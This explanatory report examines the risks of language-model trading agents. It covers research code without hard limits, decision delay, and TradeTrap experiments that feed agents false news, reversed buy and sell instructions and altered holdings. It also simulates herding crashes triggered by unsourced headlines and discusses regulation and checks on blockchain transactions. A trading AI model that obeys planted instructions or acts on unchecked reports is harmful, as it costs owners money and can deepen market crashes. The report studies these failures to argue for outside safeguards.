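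A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of this code review. Its three runs on each release agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and a separate text search covered the code for orders and risk limits. The finding that hard limits are missing is therefore more reliable than the finer ratings.

The same search found that none of the seven releases can send an order to a broker. The project's web page, Tauric Research's *TradingAgents*, says the code returns a decision and is meant for research. The missing limits can't cost anyone money without a connection to a real account.

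The danger arises when someone adds that connection, which is now easy. *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the US brokerage app Robinhood, lists tools that let an outside agent place and cancel share orders. Hobbyists already build such systems. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes how software engineer Jake Nesler connected Claude to a practice account with $100,000 of pretend money. After some tuning, his agent gained about 7 percent in 30 days, but at times it was down as much as 22 percent. He has published the code but doesn't recommend using it with real money.

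Whoever connects a research agent to a real account also has to add the limits. Some newer designs give the surrounding software more responsibility. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), for example, argues that this software must preserve the timing and provenance of data from one step to the next.

### What a four-minute decision costs

Wang and Saxena timed five runs of TradingAgents with the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning, and the median time to reach a decision was more than 240 seconds. A more capable setup would probably take longer.

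The price can move during those four minutes. If σ is the volatility over a year (the standard deviation of the yearly price change), t is the delay and T is the trading time in a year, one standard deviation of movement during the delay is about

σ × √(t / T)

For an asset with 60 percent annual volatility that trades around the clock, such as a cryptocurrency, the typical price movement over 240 seconds is 0.60 × √(240 / 31,536,000), or about 0.17 percent. US shares trade for only about 5.9 million seconds a year, so the same annual volatility concentrated in those hours gives about 0.38 percent. On a $10,000 purchase, these movements are about $17 and $38, far less than the losses from a misplaced decimal point.

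The formula assumes constant volatility, but volatility changes in a shock. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion, more than half, in 16 minutes. TradingAgents could have made at most four decisions in that time.

A limit order is a simple remedy for part of this risk. Unlike a market order, which buys at whatever price is available, it buys only at or below a stated price. It therefore works as a commit guard for the price, but it doesn't recheck the reasons for the purchase, which may also be out of date.

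An agent is harder to stop during a crash if deciding to stop takes another four minutes. Wang and Saxena recommend a separate fast path, in which ordinary code freezes new orders after an abnormal price movement without calling the model. They tested it in a simulated market with hundreds of agents.

### When the agent is wrong about its own account

An order depends on more than the price. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides a trading agent into four components: market information, strategy, account records, and trade execution. The experiments disturbed the first three, one at a time, but not execution.

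They tested two kinds of agent on past stock prices of about 100 large US companies. One chose its own tools and steps, and the other went through fixed stages of analysis, decision and order. Each started with $5,000 and traded for one month, with no fees. The table shows the return with and without each disturbance.

| False input | Agent that chose its own steps | Agent with fixed stages |
|---|---|---|
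| News | 11.6% → 5.3% | 5.8% with false news |
| Instructions, with buy and sell signals reversed | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| Record of past trades | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| Current holdings | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

Yan and colleagues interpret the fixed agent's 5.8 percent return as a sign that it resisted false news. That result is hard to judge because they report no matching run with true news, and the same agent earned only about 1 percent in its other undisturbed runs.

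The last row shows the largest effect. The fixed agent always saw that it owned a certain share, even after selling it, so it kept selling. The test allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later, at a loss if the price has risen. The agent built a short position many times larger than its capital while the market rose, and its $5,000 shrank to $1,929.

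The other agent always saw that it owned none of one share, so it kept buying. At one point 63 percent of its money was in a single share, compared with at most 39 percent in the undisturbed run. Its return improved from 7.8 to 9.8 percent only because the share happened to rise, so a builder who looked only at the profit would have missed the fault.

An agent can also lose track of its holdings when nobody has altered them. In another test, Yan and colleagues supplied false prices and news but left the account alone. The agent sold everything on 23 October, and the next day it chose not to trade, on the false assumption that it still held nine Apple shares.

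One month is too short to estimate typical losses, and in a falling market the short position would have made money. But the mechanism would be the same in any month, and an outage or a delayed update from the broker could trigger it as easily as tampering. Throughout the test, the correct record of trades was in a separate file that the agent didn't read. Before each order, code could have taken the holdings from such a record and refused the order if it would push the position past a limit. This would have stopped both the repeated selling and the repeated buying.

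### Agreement between models

Wang and Saxena's review asks for a second source. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, propose something that sounds similar but checks less. Their system has several language models research the same share separately, splits their reports into single claims and groups the claims that match. Each group receives the score

α × support + (1 − α) × cohesion

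Support is the share of reports that contain the claim, and cohesion measures how closely the versions agree in wording and numbers. α sets their relative weight. The trading module relies mainly on claims with high scores.

Suppose three models research XYZ. If two report a price of $20.00 and one misreads it as $2.00, the correct price wins with two-thirds support. If all three read the same faulty website, the false price wins with full support.

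Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can also suppress correct evidence that only a minority of the models report. If only one of the three models finds the date XYZ's lock-up ends, that date has a support of one third, and the trading module may disregard it.

In tests on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024, the filter raised the average return from about 10 to 26 percent, but the largest fall from a peak also grew, from about 3 to 8 percent. Nvidia's price rose steeply that quarter, so part of the gain may have come from investing more rather than from better information. Adding a memory of past decisions and their results then reduced the risk and slightly lowered the return.

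Li and colleagues also measured what each stage of a chain like TradingAgents contributes. Adding a trader to combine the analysts' work greatly reduced losses compared with using analysts alone. Adding a risk manager after the trader brought no consistent benefit, and they left it out of their later tests. Those runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, but a risk manager using a newer model would still be limited if it read only the same reports as the trader.

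### The rules for conventional algorithms

Computer programs traded shares long before language models existed, and regulators already require limits outside the trading logic. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct market access. As Wang and Saxena explain, these brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule also requires controls against erroneous orders, such as duplicates and orders of an unreasonable size or price.

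In the European Union, the regulation RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them. It also requires them to have a kill function that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

The losses of Knight Capital, a large US broker, show why these limits have to work automatically. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new software for sending orders missed one of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders reaching that server activated an old, unused function. This function no longer worked with the code that counted shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

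Knight's system didn't involve a language model, but its fault resembles the one in *TradeTrap*, where an agent kept buying because its holding always appeared to be zero. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

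Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, an agent that needed four minutes to decide whether to stop would have lost another $40 million. Rule 15c3-5 already applied in 2012, and the SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight, with a penalty of $12 million.

Wang and Saxena conclude that the 15 designs fall below the standard for conventional algorithms. That is a little harsh for research code, because the US rule applies to the broker, not the programmer, and an order from a customer's agent still has to pass the broker's controls.

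Those controls protect the broker and the market more than the customer. Suppose the fund keeps its $200,000 at a broker and its agent orders $100,000 of a stock instead of $10,000. The fund can pay, so the order is within its credit limit, and the amount may be too ordinary to look like an error. The broker doesn't know about the fund's 5 percent rule, so the fund has to enforce it with its own code.

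### How regulators treat AI agents in 2026

The SEC and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, apply their existing rules to whatever technology a firm uses, according to the law firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel's guide *AI Compliance Considerations* (2025). Neither has separate rules for AI trading agents. The SEC proposed specific requirements for predictive technology in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

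FINRA's 2026 report on its supervision of brokers treats AI agents as a new area of risk. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* summarises the report's warnings, which include agents acting without a person's approval or going beyond what the user intended. FINRA recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where a person needs to supervise them. Brokers have a lot of freedom in how they follow these recommendations.

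The extent of a broker's duties is less clear when the agent belongs to somebody else. Robinhood classifies the agents that customers connect as third-party tools, which it doesn't control, supervise or audit. On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about such products and wanted answers by 31 July. The questions included when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe*. In an August comparison of trading platforms, Finder knew of no public reply.

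### What the retail products limit

Several US platforms began offering trading agents to ordinary customers in 2026. Robinhood launched its product on 27 May and had more than 150,000 agent accounts by September, according to Wang and Saxena. Finder compared the safeguards that five platforms describe in their own documents.

| Platform | Limit on the agent | The customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate account that the customer funds | Gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent |
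| Public | All actions stay within one brokerage system | Approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | Trading rules set in advance | Writes the rules and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase (for Agents) | A separate account with caps on capital and trade size, and a list of permitted assets | Sets the caps and the list |
| Webull | No separate account described | Verifies orders and monitors positions |

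On all five, the customer bears the loss from a mistaken trade. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that agents can "act on incomplete or outdated information", and the customer accepts responsibility for the trades that result. US investor insurance covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, not bad or unintended trades. But LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that a contract between broker and customer doesn't determine what the regulator can demand of the broker.

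The separate account is the most useful of these safeguards because it works even if every module is wrong. If the fund put only $10,000 into such an account, and the account couldn't borrow, an order for $100,000 would fail for lack of money. A series of smaller orders would also fail once the money ran out, whereas a cap on the size of each trade would let them all through. The agent could still put the whole $10,000 into one unsuitable share or lose it in a series of bad trades. A list of permitted assets reduces the first risk, and a limit on total losses would reduce the second.

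A notification is weaker because it arrives after the trade, whereas approval before each order gives the customer a chance to stop a mistake. According to Finder, Robinhood turns approval on by default for agents that customers build in its app. For outside agents, Robinhood (2026) promised at launch only that they would show a preview of an order "when appropriate". In the Apple example, a preview showing only the share, amount and price would have looked unremarkable. To judge that order, the customer would also have needed to see that its sentiment score came from 34 items and that earnings had fallen by 34 percent.

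## When many trading agents act on the same unchecked report

A separate account limits how much one customer's agent can lose, but it doesn't limit what many agents together do to the market. If one agent sells 300 shares because of a false headline, other traders buy them at close to the old price, and the mistake costs only the agent's owner. If 300 agents get the same headline and sell within a few minutes, there are too few buyers at the old price, and the price drops. Every agent uses the price as an input, so the drop can set off more sales, including sales by agents that never received the headline.

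Wang and Saxena found that none of 15 published designs describes a way to halt trading that doesn't depend on a model. They also estimated the harm such gaps could cause by recording how three language models trade on false news, then having hundreds of simulated agents trade the same way in one market.

### How three models trade on an unsourced headline

GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each responded to 108 market snapshots three times. Each response had to be a single order to buy, sell or hold. Every snapshot gave a stock's recent prices and said the agent held 300 shares. Half of the snapshots also included one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The snapshots varied in the company, the price change over the last five minutes (from −6 to +6 percent), and whether the agent had just bought its shares or was already down 3 percent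 on them.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the headline, and Luna sold in 77 percent. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. The models couldn't look anything up, but they could have kept the shares or sold only some of them.

Without the headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just fallen 6 percent and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. When many agents use a model that sells as prices fall, they can deepen a crash that something else started.

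Wang and Saxena then tested other bad news, such as a chief executive resigning, and a prompt that imitates a trading firm, in which analysts summarise the snapshot and a risk manager urges caution. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination of headline and prompt, and Luna sold in at least 20. The firm existed only in the prompt, so a full chain of modules might behave differently, but a chain that ends in one trading model could well react the same way.

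### Replaying four real hoaxes

The models also received four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. One was the fake Emulex press release of 2000. Another was a 2013 tweet from a hijacked account of the news agency Associated Press (AP), which reported that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Automated systems traded on the tweet before anyone checked it, and the market lost $136 billion in minutes. The other two were a 2022 tweet from a fake account of the drug company Eli Lilly and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon.

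| Hoax | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold | Luna sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, with "the President" in place of Obama's name | 99% | 96% | under 4% |
| Pentagon report | 99% | 90% | under 4% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 25% | 97% | 0% |

Wang and Saxena replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President" in the AP tweet because Gemini had apparently remembered the event instead of judging the claim. With the original wording, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. With the new wording, it sold in 96 percent. Remembering an old hoax doesn't help an agent detect a new one, so a builder who tests an agent on famous hoaxes may get a far too favourable result.

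Luna was more careful with the AP and Pentagon reports, and nearly all of its replies said the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, which looked like an ordinary company announcement.

### The simulated market

The simulation covers an hour of trading in one stock, in one-second steps. A share's true value is always $100. Selling lowers the price and buying raises it. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Their buying rate is 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

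At first, an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents, and the value traders remove half of that within about 20 seconds. This is why a single agent's mistake stays small. With steady selling, the price settles where the value traders buy as fast as the others sell:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

Each agent holds 300 shares and makes one decision every 240 seconds, the time that Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents. The agents start their cycles at different moments, and each buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its language model. If n agents all sell within one cycle, they sell n × 300 / 240 shares a second, and by the formula the price falls by about n/64 dollars, or about $6 for 400 agents.

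The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6 percent, because orders arrive in uneven bursts and each order moves the price up to five times as far once the price is volatile. Wang and Saxena added the volatility rule because buyers became scarce in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when nearly $1 trillion of US share value disappeared within minutes before prices recovered.

A fall to at least 5 percent below the true value counts here as a flash crash. Without agents, the fake SEC headline lowered the price by only 0.1 percent. It caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 percent with 150, and 92 percent with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever of the three models the agents used.

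In one run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes, but too late for the agents' owners. In such runs, the agents sold 63 percent of the shares at least 5 percent below their true value.

Crashes also happened without false news. In one test, an outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which by itself lowered the price by 2.6 percent. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the sale led to a flash crash in 94 percent of runs. A larger outside sale, about as severe as the 2010 crash, lowered the price by 9.2 percent without agents and by 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. Luna agents made neither fall worse because they don't trade on price alone.

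Every input in these last tests was true. Checking the price against a second exchange would have found no error, and the agents would still have sold. The harm came from many agents treating the same fall in price as a reason to sell.

The estimates for each market state are based on nine answers from a model, so some results are uncertain. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the large crash to between 15.8 and 18.1 percent. The result for the smaller sale varied much more, with 300 agents causing a crash in anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of runs.

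### What each control did

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work outside the language model. The first lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The second, the freeze they recommend, blocks new orders for ten minutes after an abnormally large fall within a minute. The third imposes hard limits, capping each position at 300 shares and stopping an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent. They also tested the pause that US exchanges use. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

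| Control | Fake headline | Smaller outside sale | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Checking a second source removed the effect of the headline, because nobody in the simulation confirmed it. The check didn't reduce the effect of the outside sales, because there the agents were reacting to the price. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs, which fits the earlier finding that 200 agents are usually enough to cause a crash.

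Trading agents would still act on a false report if they treated a second outlet's copy of it as confirmation. Checking only the publisher's name would also fail, since the false AP tweet came from AP's real account and the fake Emulex release came through a genuine news service.

The hard limits kept the agents from deepening the large crash, because an agent that had lost 3 percent stopped before it could sell into the fall. They were less reliable against the headline, and 6 percent of runs still crashed after it. The agents sold on the news before any of them had lost money, so the loss limit was not triggered.

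The freeze worked in all three tests because it doesn't depend on why the price is falling. It halts trading when the price falls by three times its normal one-minute variation, which is roughly 0.2 percent in this very calm market. The agents' own trades can set it off. Without a shock, it averaged 0.6 halts an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 with Gemini agents, which trade more. Loosening the trigger to five times the normal variation reduced these false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 and still kept the agents from adding much to any fall. Real prices jump more often than the simulated one, so a real freeze would probably need a looser trigger or cause more false halts.

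### Why the exchange pause didn't start

A rule called Limit Up-Limit Down makes US exchanges pause trading in large stocks whose prices move too far too fast. In the simulated version, the price can't go more than 5 percent above or below its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The fake headline triggered no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, and the five-minute average fell along with the price. If the price slides steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average is then $96.80. The limit is 5 percent below that, or $91.96, so a share that has lost 8 percent is still just inside it.

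The large outside sale was faster and did trigger the pause, about twice per run. The agents' orders queued during each pause and went through afterwards, and the price still fell by 12.9 percent.

### Why selling at a loss and deciding faster made crashes worse

The hard limits stop an agent that has lost 3 percent without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena tried a stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same 3 percent threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first forced sales pushed the price below the next agents' thresholds, and those agents' sales pushed it lower again. The freeze couldn't prevent this because stop-loss orders don't pass through it.

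The collapse is probably exaggerated, because all the agents use the same threshold and appear to start from about the same price, whereas real investors buy at many different prices. A stop-loss still limits the loss for a lone trader in a busy market. But a builder whose agent resembles thousands of others has good reason to design it to halt and call a person when it breaches a limit.

If the bad news is true, halting leaves the investor with a share whose price should fall. In a test where the true value dropped by 8 percent, agents without controls pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who had held on. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. That result depends on value traders who know the new value immediately. After a real accounting fraud, it may take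 weeks for anyone to know the new value, and a halted agent could keep the share throughout its fall.

In the simulation, the large crash deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 percent when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, because the agents sold into the fall sooner and the value traders had less time to absorb each wave of selling. With the freeze and hard limits in place, the fall stayed close to the 9.2 percent of a market without agents. Speed is useful in the code that stops orders, and agents that reason faster still need that code.

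### How far this carries to real markets

The simulated share is thinly traded. Selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6 percent, whereas the same sale would hardly move the largest US stocks. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is only about 1 percent of the agent accounts Robinhood has reported.

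That comparison overstates how close the danger is. Each simulated investor has $30,000 in this one stock, probably more than most customers would give to an agent. If the average holding were $3,000, a similar crash would take roughly 15,000 agents, all holding the same stock and selling it within minutes.

The timing of the sales matters even more. The simulated agents all work on a 240-second cycle, so their sales arrive together. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the headline crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, compared with 100 percent on the shared cycle. But with 600 agents, the rate was still 97 percent. Many real agents decide once a day, which would spread their orders much further unless their owners all schedule them for when the market opens.

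Selling in smaller pieces also raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Splitting each sale into four orders eliminated the headline crashes with 200 agents, but every run with 400 or more agents still crashed.

Making the agents less alike had mixed results. Wang and Saxena gave them five investor characters, from a cautious retiree to a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, headline crashes fell to 4 percent of runs because some characters held on to their shares. But the momentum traders sold whenever the price fell. As a result, 400 Luna agents, which had been harmless in the outside sales, turned the smaller sale into a crash every time.

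The simulation also leaves out things that could make a real crash worse or milder. It has only one stock, so a crash can't spread to related companies, and traders can't check those companies' prices to judge whether a fall makes sense. Its value traders never doubt the true value or run out of money. In a real panic some would hesitate, but the company could also deny the story within minutes.

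Agents that follow a table of earlier answers don't respond to the market they are in, so Wang and Saxena also had Luna make the decisions live for the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, 9 of 10 runs crashed, the same as with the table. Together, the tests make it plausible that agents which share a news feed can crash a thin stock, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many agents it would take to crash any real one.

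### Whether different models would disagree

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether a market is safer when its agents come from several companies, using seven models and 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they worked out how strongly its trades responded to the gap between a share's price and its fair value. They then compared the part of each model's trading that this gap didn't explain, such as reactions to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion.

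Adding more traders of this kind soon stops helping, as it does with judges whose errors are correlated. Even in a very large group, the variance of the average leftover reaction would be about half that of a single model (0.010 compared with 0.021).

More capable models had more similar reactions, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them. Still, Wang and Saxena's results with mixed populations are consistent with this. 200 agents divided among their three models still crashed the market in 92 percent of headline runs.

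In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, replacing random traders with language models kept the price closer to the true value, as long as the models had a reasonably accurate estimate of it, so acting alike isn't harmful in itself. The researchers then told every agent, in eight comments each round, that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error with only random traders.

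Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in that test, traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measures how readily they follow instructions. A trading module has the same weakness if it treats an analyst's report as an instruction.

Both studies are simulations, and evidence from real markets is still missing. *Agentic Trading*, a survey published in May 2026, lists simultaneous stop-loss sales as a plausible risk but notes a lack of studies on the combined effect of many agents on a market.

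### What central banks have said

Central banks have warned about this kind of herding. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* said that AI-based strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. But that October, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

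*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. In the same month, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* adds that 87 percent of the people the Fed surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure also reflects worries about cyberattacks and the financing of AI companies, so it is weak evidence about trading agents.

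These warnings concern where the market may be heading. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. In an October survey of UK financial firms, 46 percent of those that answered in full used agents that can act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers all kinds of financial work and doesn't count agents that retail customers connect to their own accounts.

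The Bank is also running tests focused on herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). One is a joint project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. The aims include finding out what makes the agents act alike and which interventions help.

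In *Agents of change* (June 2026), the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that the trigger would need careful design, since a pause based on a five-minute average missed the headline crashes.

The freeze also ran on every agent in the simulation. A builder who adds a freeze only to their own agent keeps it from selling near the bottom but can't stop a crash that other people's agents cause. A broker could apply both the freeze and the hard limits to all its customers' agents at once, because the freeze needs only prices, the hard limits need only prices and positions, and the broker already has that data.

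## Blockchain agents: checks before an irreversible transfer

A blockchain usually records a payment within seconds, and nobody can reverse it afterwards. Settlement in traditional markets takes a day or two, which leaves time for a person to review a trade, according to Crypto Valley Journal's summary of a report by the crypto exchange Bitget and the security firm SlowMist. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because a share trade is binding as soon as it executes, and a broker or an exchange must agree to undo it.

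Blockchains also offer a protection that most payment systems lack. A transaction can contain conditions, and if one fails, the network cancels everything the transaction did. The sender loses only the network fee, called gas. Such a condition is a commit guard, like the ones in databases, because the check and the transfer happen in one step. The builder still has to choose the right conditions and supply them with reliable values.

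### Address, token and units

The simplest checks cover the transaction's fields. The pattern of capital letters in an Ethereum address works as a checksum, so code can detect most typing errors. The checksum can't detect a correctly written address that belongs to the wrong person, and Bankrbot's payment would have passed this check. The harness should therefore take recipients from a list that the owner has approved. It should also identify a token by its contract address, because anyone can issue a token called XYZ.

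Units are harder to get right. A blockchain stores amounts as whole numbers, and each token's contract sets the number of decimal places. Many tokens use 18, so 500 XYZ would be stored as 500 × 10¹⁸. USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, uses 6 on Ethereum. If a module used 6 for XYZ, it would send half a billionth of one token. If it used 18 for USDC, the payment would be a trillion times too large and would fail because the wallet wouldn't hold enough. But an approval for that amount, which lets a contract withdraw tokens from the wallet later, would go through because it doesn't require a balance.

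*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some weaker models, when told to send 15 percent of a wallet's BNB (the currency of BNB Smart Chain), sent 15 BNB instead. No format check would catch this mistake. From a wallet with 40 BNB, the transfer would be two and a half times the right amount, and the network would still report success. The paper's test wallet received 100 BNB at the start, and 15 percent of that is 15 BNB, so a test for this mistake needs a different balance.

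### How often models write the wrong transaction

Yang and colleagues had 20 models write scripts for 107 blockchain tasks, five times each, and ran them on a copy of BNB Smart Chain. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed every check on an average of 76 tasks. Across all models, about 41 percent of attempts passed. In about 23 percent, the script didn't run or the network cancelled the transaction. Such failures cost little money, and are less dangerous than a transaction that runs but does something other than the task.

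Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured that difference in *Intent2Tx*. They took real Ethereum transactions, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a request a user might have made for each one, and asked 16 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, to turn the request back into a transaction. They ran both versions on a copy of Ethereum as it stood just before the original transaction and compared the resulting balances.

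GPT-5.2's transactions ran in 61.8 percent of cases and gave the same result as the original in 54.1 percent. With three similar examples in the prompt, the figures rose to 74.4 and 69.7 percent. About one in eight of the transactions that ran had a different result without the examples, and about one in sixteen with them. Some of those may still have satisfied the request, which often left details open. A transaction that runs still isn't necessarily the one the user wanted, though these models are about a year old and newer ones probably do better.

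### Simulating the transaction

A simulation runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and lists what would change, such as "10,000 USDC out, 500 XYZ in". It reveals transactions that would fail and transfers that the description doesn't mention. Some wallets do this automatically. MetaMask's product for agents, for example, simulates each transaction before executing it, according to the company's *Architecture* page.

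A check still has to compare the simulated list of changes with the task, because a mistaken transaction can simulate without error. An order for 5,000 XYZ does, and so would Lobstar Wilde's gift of 52 million tokens.

A simulation can also go out of date before the transaction runs. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested guards on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful. In 50 of the harmful ones, the price moved, a contract's owner replaced its code, or a token's transfer fee went up between the check and the execution. A guard that simulated each transaction and checked the result against a policy stopped 81 of the other 90 harmful scenarios but none of these 50. In these scenarios the change always came at the worst moment, and Ghosh hasn't measured how often such changes affect real transactions.

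Giving the simulation's results to a second model can make it miss some harmful transactions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 of the scenarios and stopped 58.3 percent of the harmful ones, with or without the results. The results helped it catch a fake exchange in all five cases, up from one. But when a contract's code changed after the check, it approved all five transactions, compared with two without the results. These samples are small, but a plausible explanation is that the simulation made the reviewer more confident, although it was accurate only for a state that no longer existed when the transaction ran.

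### Minimum output and deadlines

A swap exchanges one token for another through a contract. The agent can set a minimum output, and the contract cancels the swap if it would pay out less.

Suppose the fund sells 1 ETH when the true price is $3,000 and accepts a shortfall of 0.5 percent. The minimum is then

3,000 × (1 − 0.005) = 2,985

If only $2,970 is on offer, the swap cancels. But if the research module wrongly reports a price of $2,700 and the action module computes the minimum from it without checking, the minimum falls to $2,686.50 and the same swap goes through.

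| Price used for the limit | Minimum | $2,995 on offer | $2,970 on offer | $2,700 on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 (correct) | $2,985.00 | Sells | Cancels | Cancels |
| $2,700 (too low) | $2,686.50 | Sells | Sells | Sells |
| $3,300 (too high) | $3,283.50 | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |

A price that is too low removes the protection, and one that is too high blocks every sound trade. A price that is too low is harder to notice because the trades succeed.

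Using the exchange's quote doesn't solve the problem. If the exchange quotes $2,970, the minimum becomes $2,955.15 and the sale goes through. Like the slippage limit in the XYZ trade, this minimum protects only against price changes after the quote. The harness should calculate the minimum from a price source that the research module doesn't use. It can also compare the two prices and stop if they differ by more than about 2 percent. In several of Ghosh's scenarios, the misled agent had set the minimum to zero, which is another reason not to let the model choose it.

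A transaction can wait in a queue when the network is busy, so a deadline cancels the swap if it hasn't executed by a certain time. For an asset with 60 percent annual volatility, the typical price movement is about 0.12 percent in two minutes and 0.64 percent in an hour. After an hour, a minimum set 0.5 percent below the old price may be far from the market price. Like a limit order, the minimum also doesn't recheck the reasons for the trade. In a related example from Tang and colleagues, an agent checks the network at a quiet moment and later uses that reading to promise a withdrawal time, although the network has since become congested.

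### When the order itself moves the price

Many blockchain exchanges are pools that hold two tokens and set the price from the ratio between them. In the simplest kind, the product of the two amounts stays the same after each trade, apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH and $300,000, which gives a price of $3,000. The fund sells 10 ETH, so the pool now holds 110 ETH and must keep

100 × 300,000 / 110 = $272,727

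The fund receives the other $27,273, or about $2,727 per ETH. That is 9.1 percent below the starting price, even though nobody else has traded. The exchange's quote already includes this drop, so a limit of 0.5 percent below the quote lets the sale through. Blocking the sale requires a separate limit on price impact, which compares the quote with the price before the trade.

*DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models include such a limit. Two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, turned requests into trading workflows, which were run on a local test exchange. A trade counted as unsafe if its own price impact was over 5 percent. With ordinary prompts and no attacker, each combination of model and prompt produced 14 to 19 unsafe trades, about a third of the cases with a clear outcome. When the prompt explicitly asked for a safe workflow, neither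 model produced an unsafe trade.

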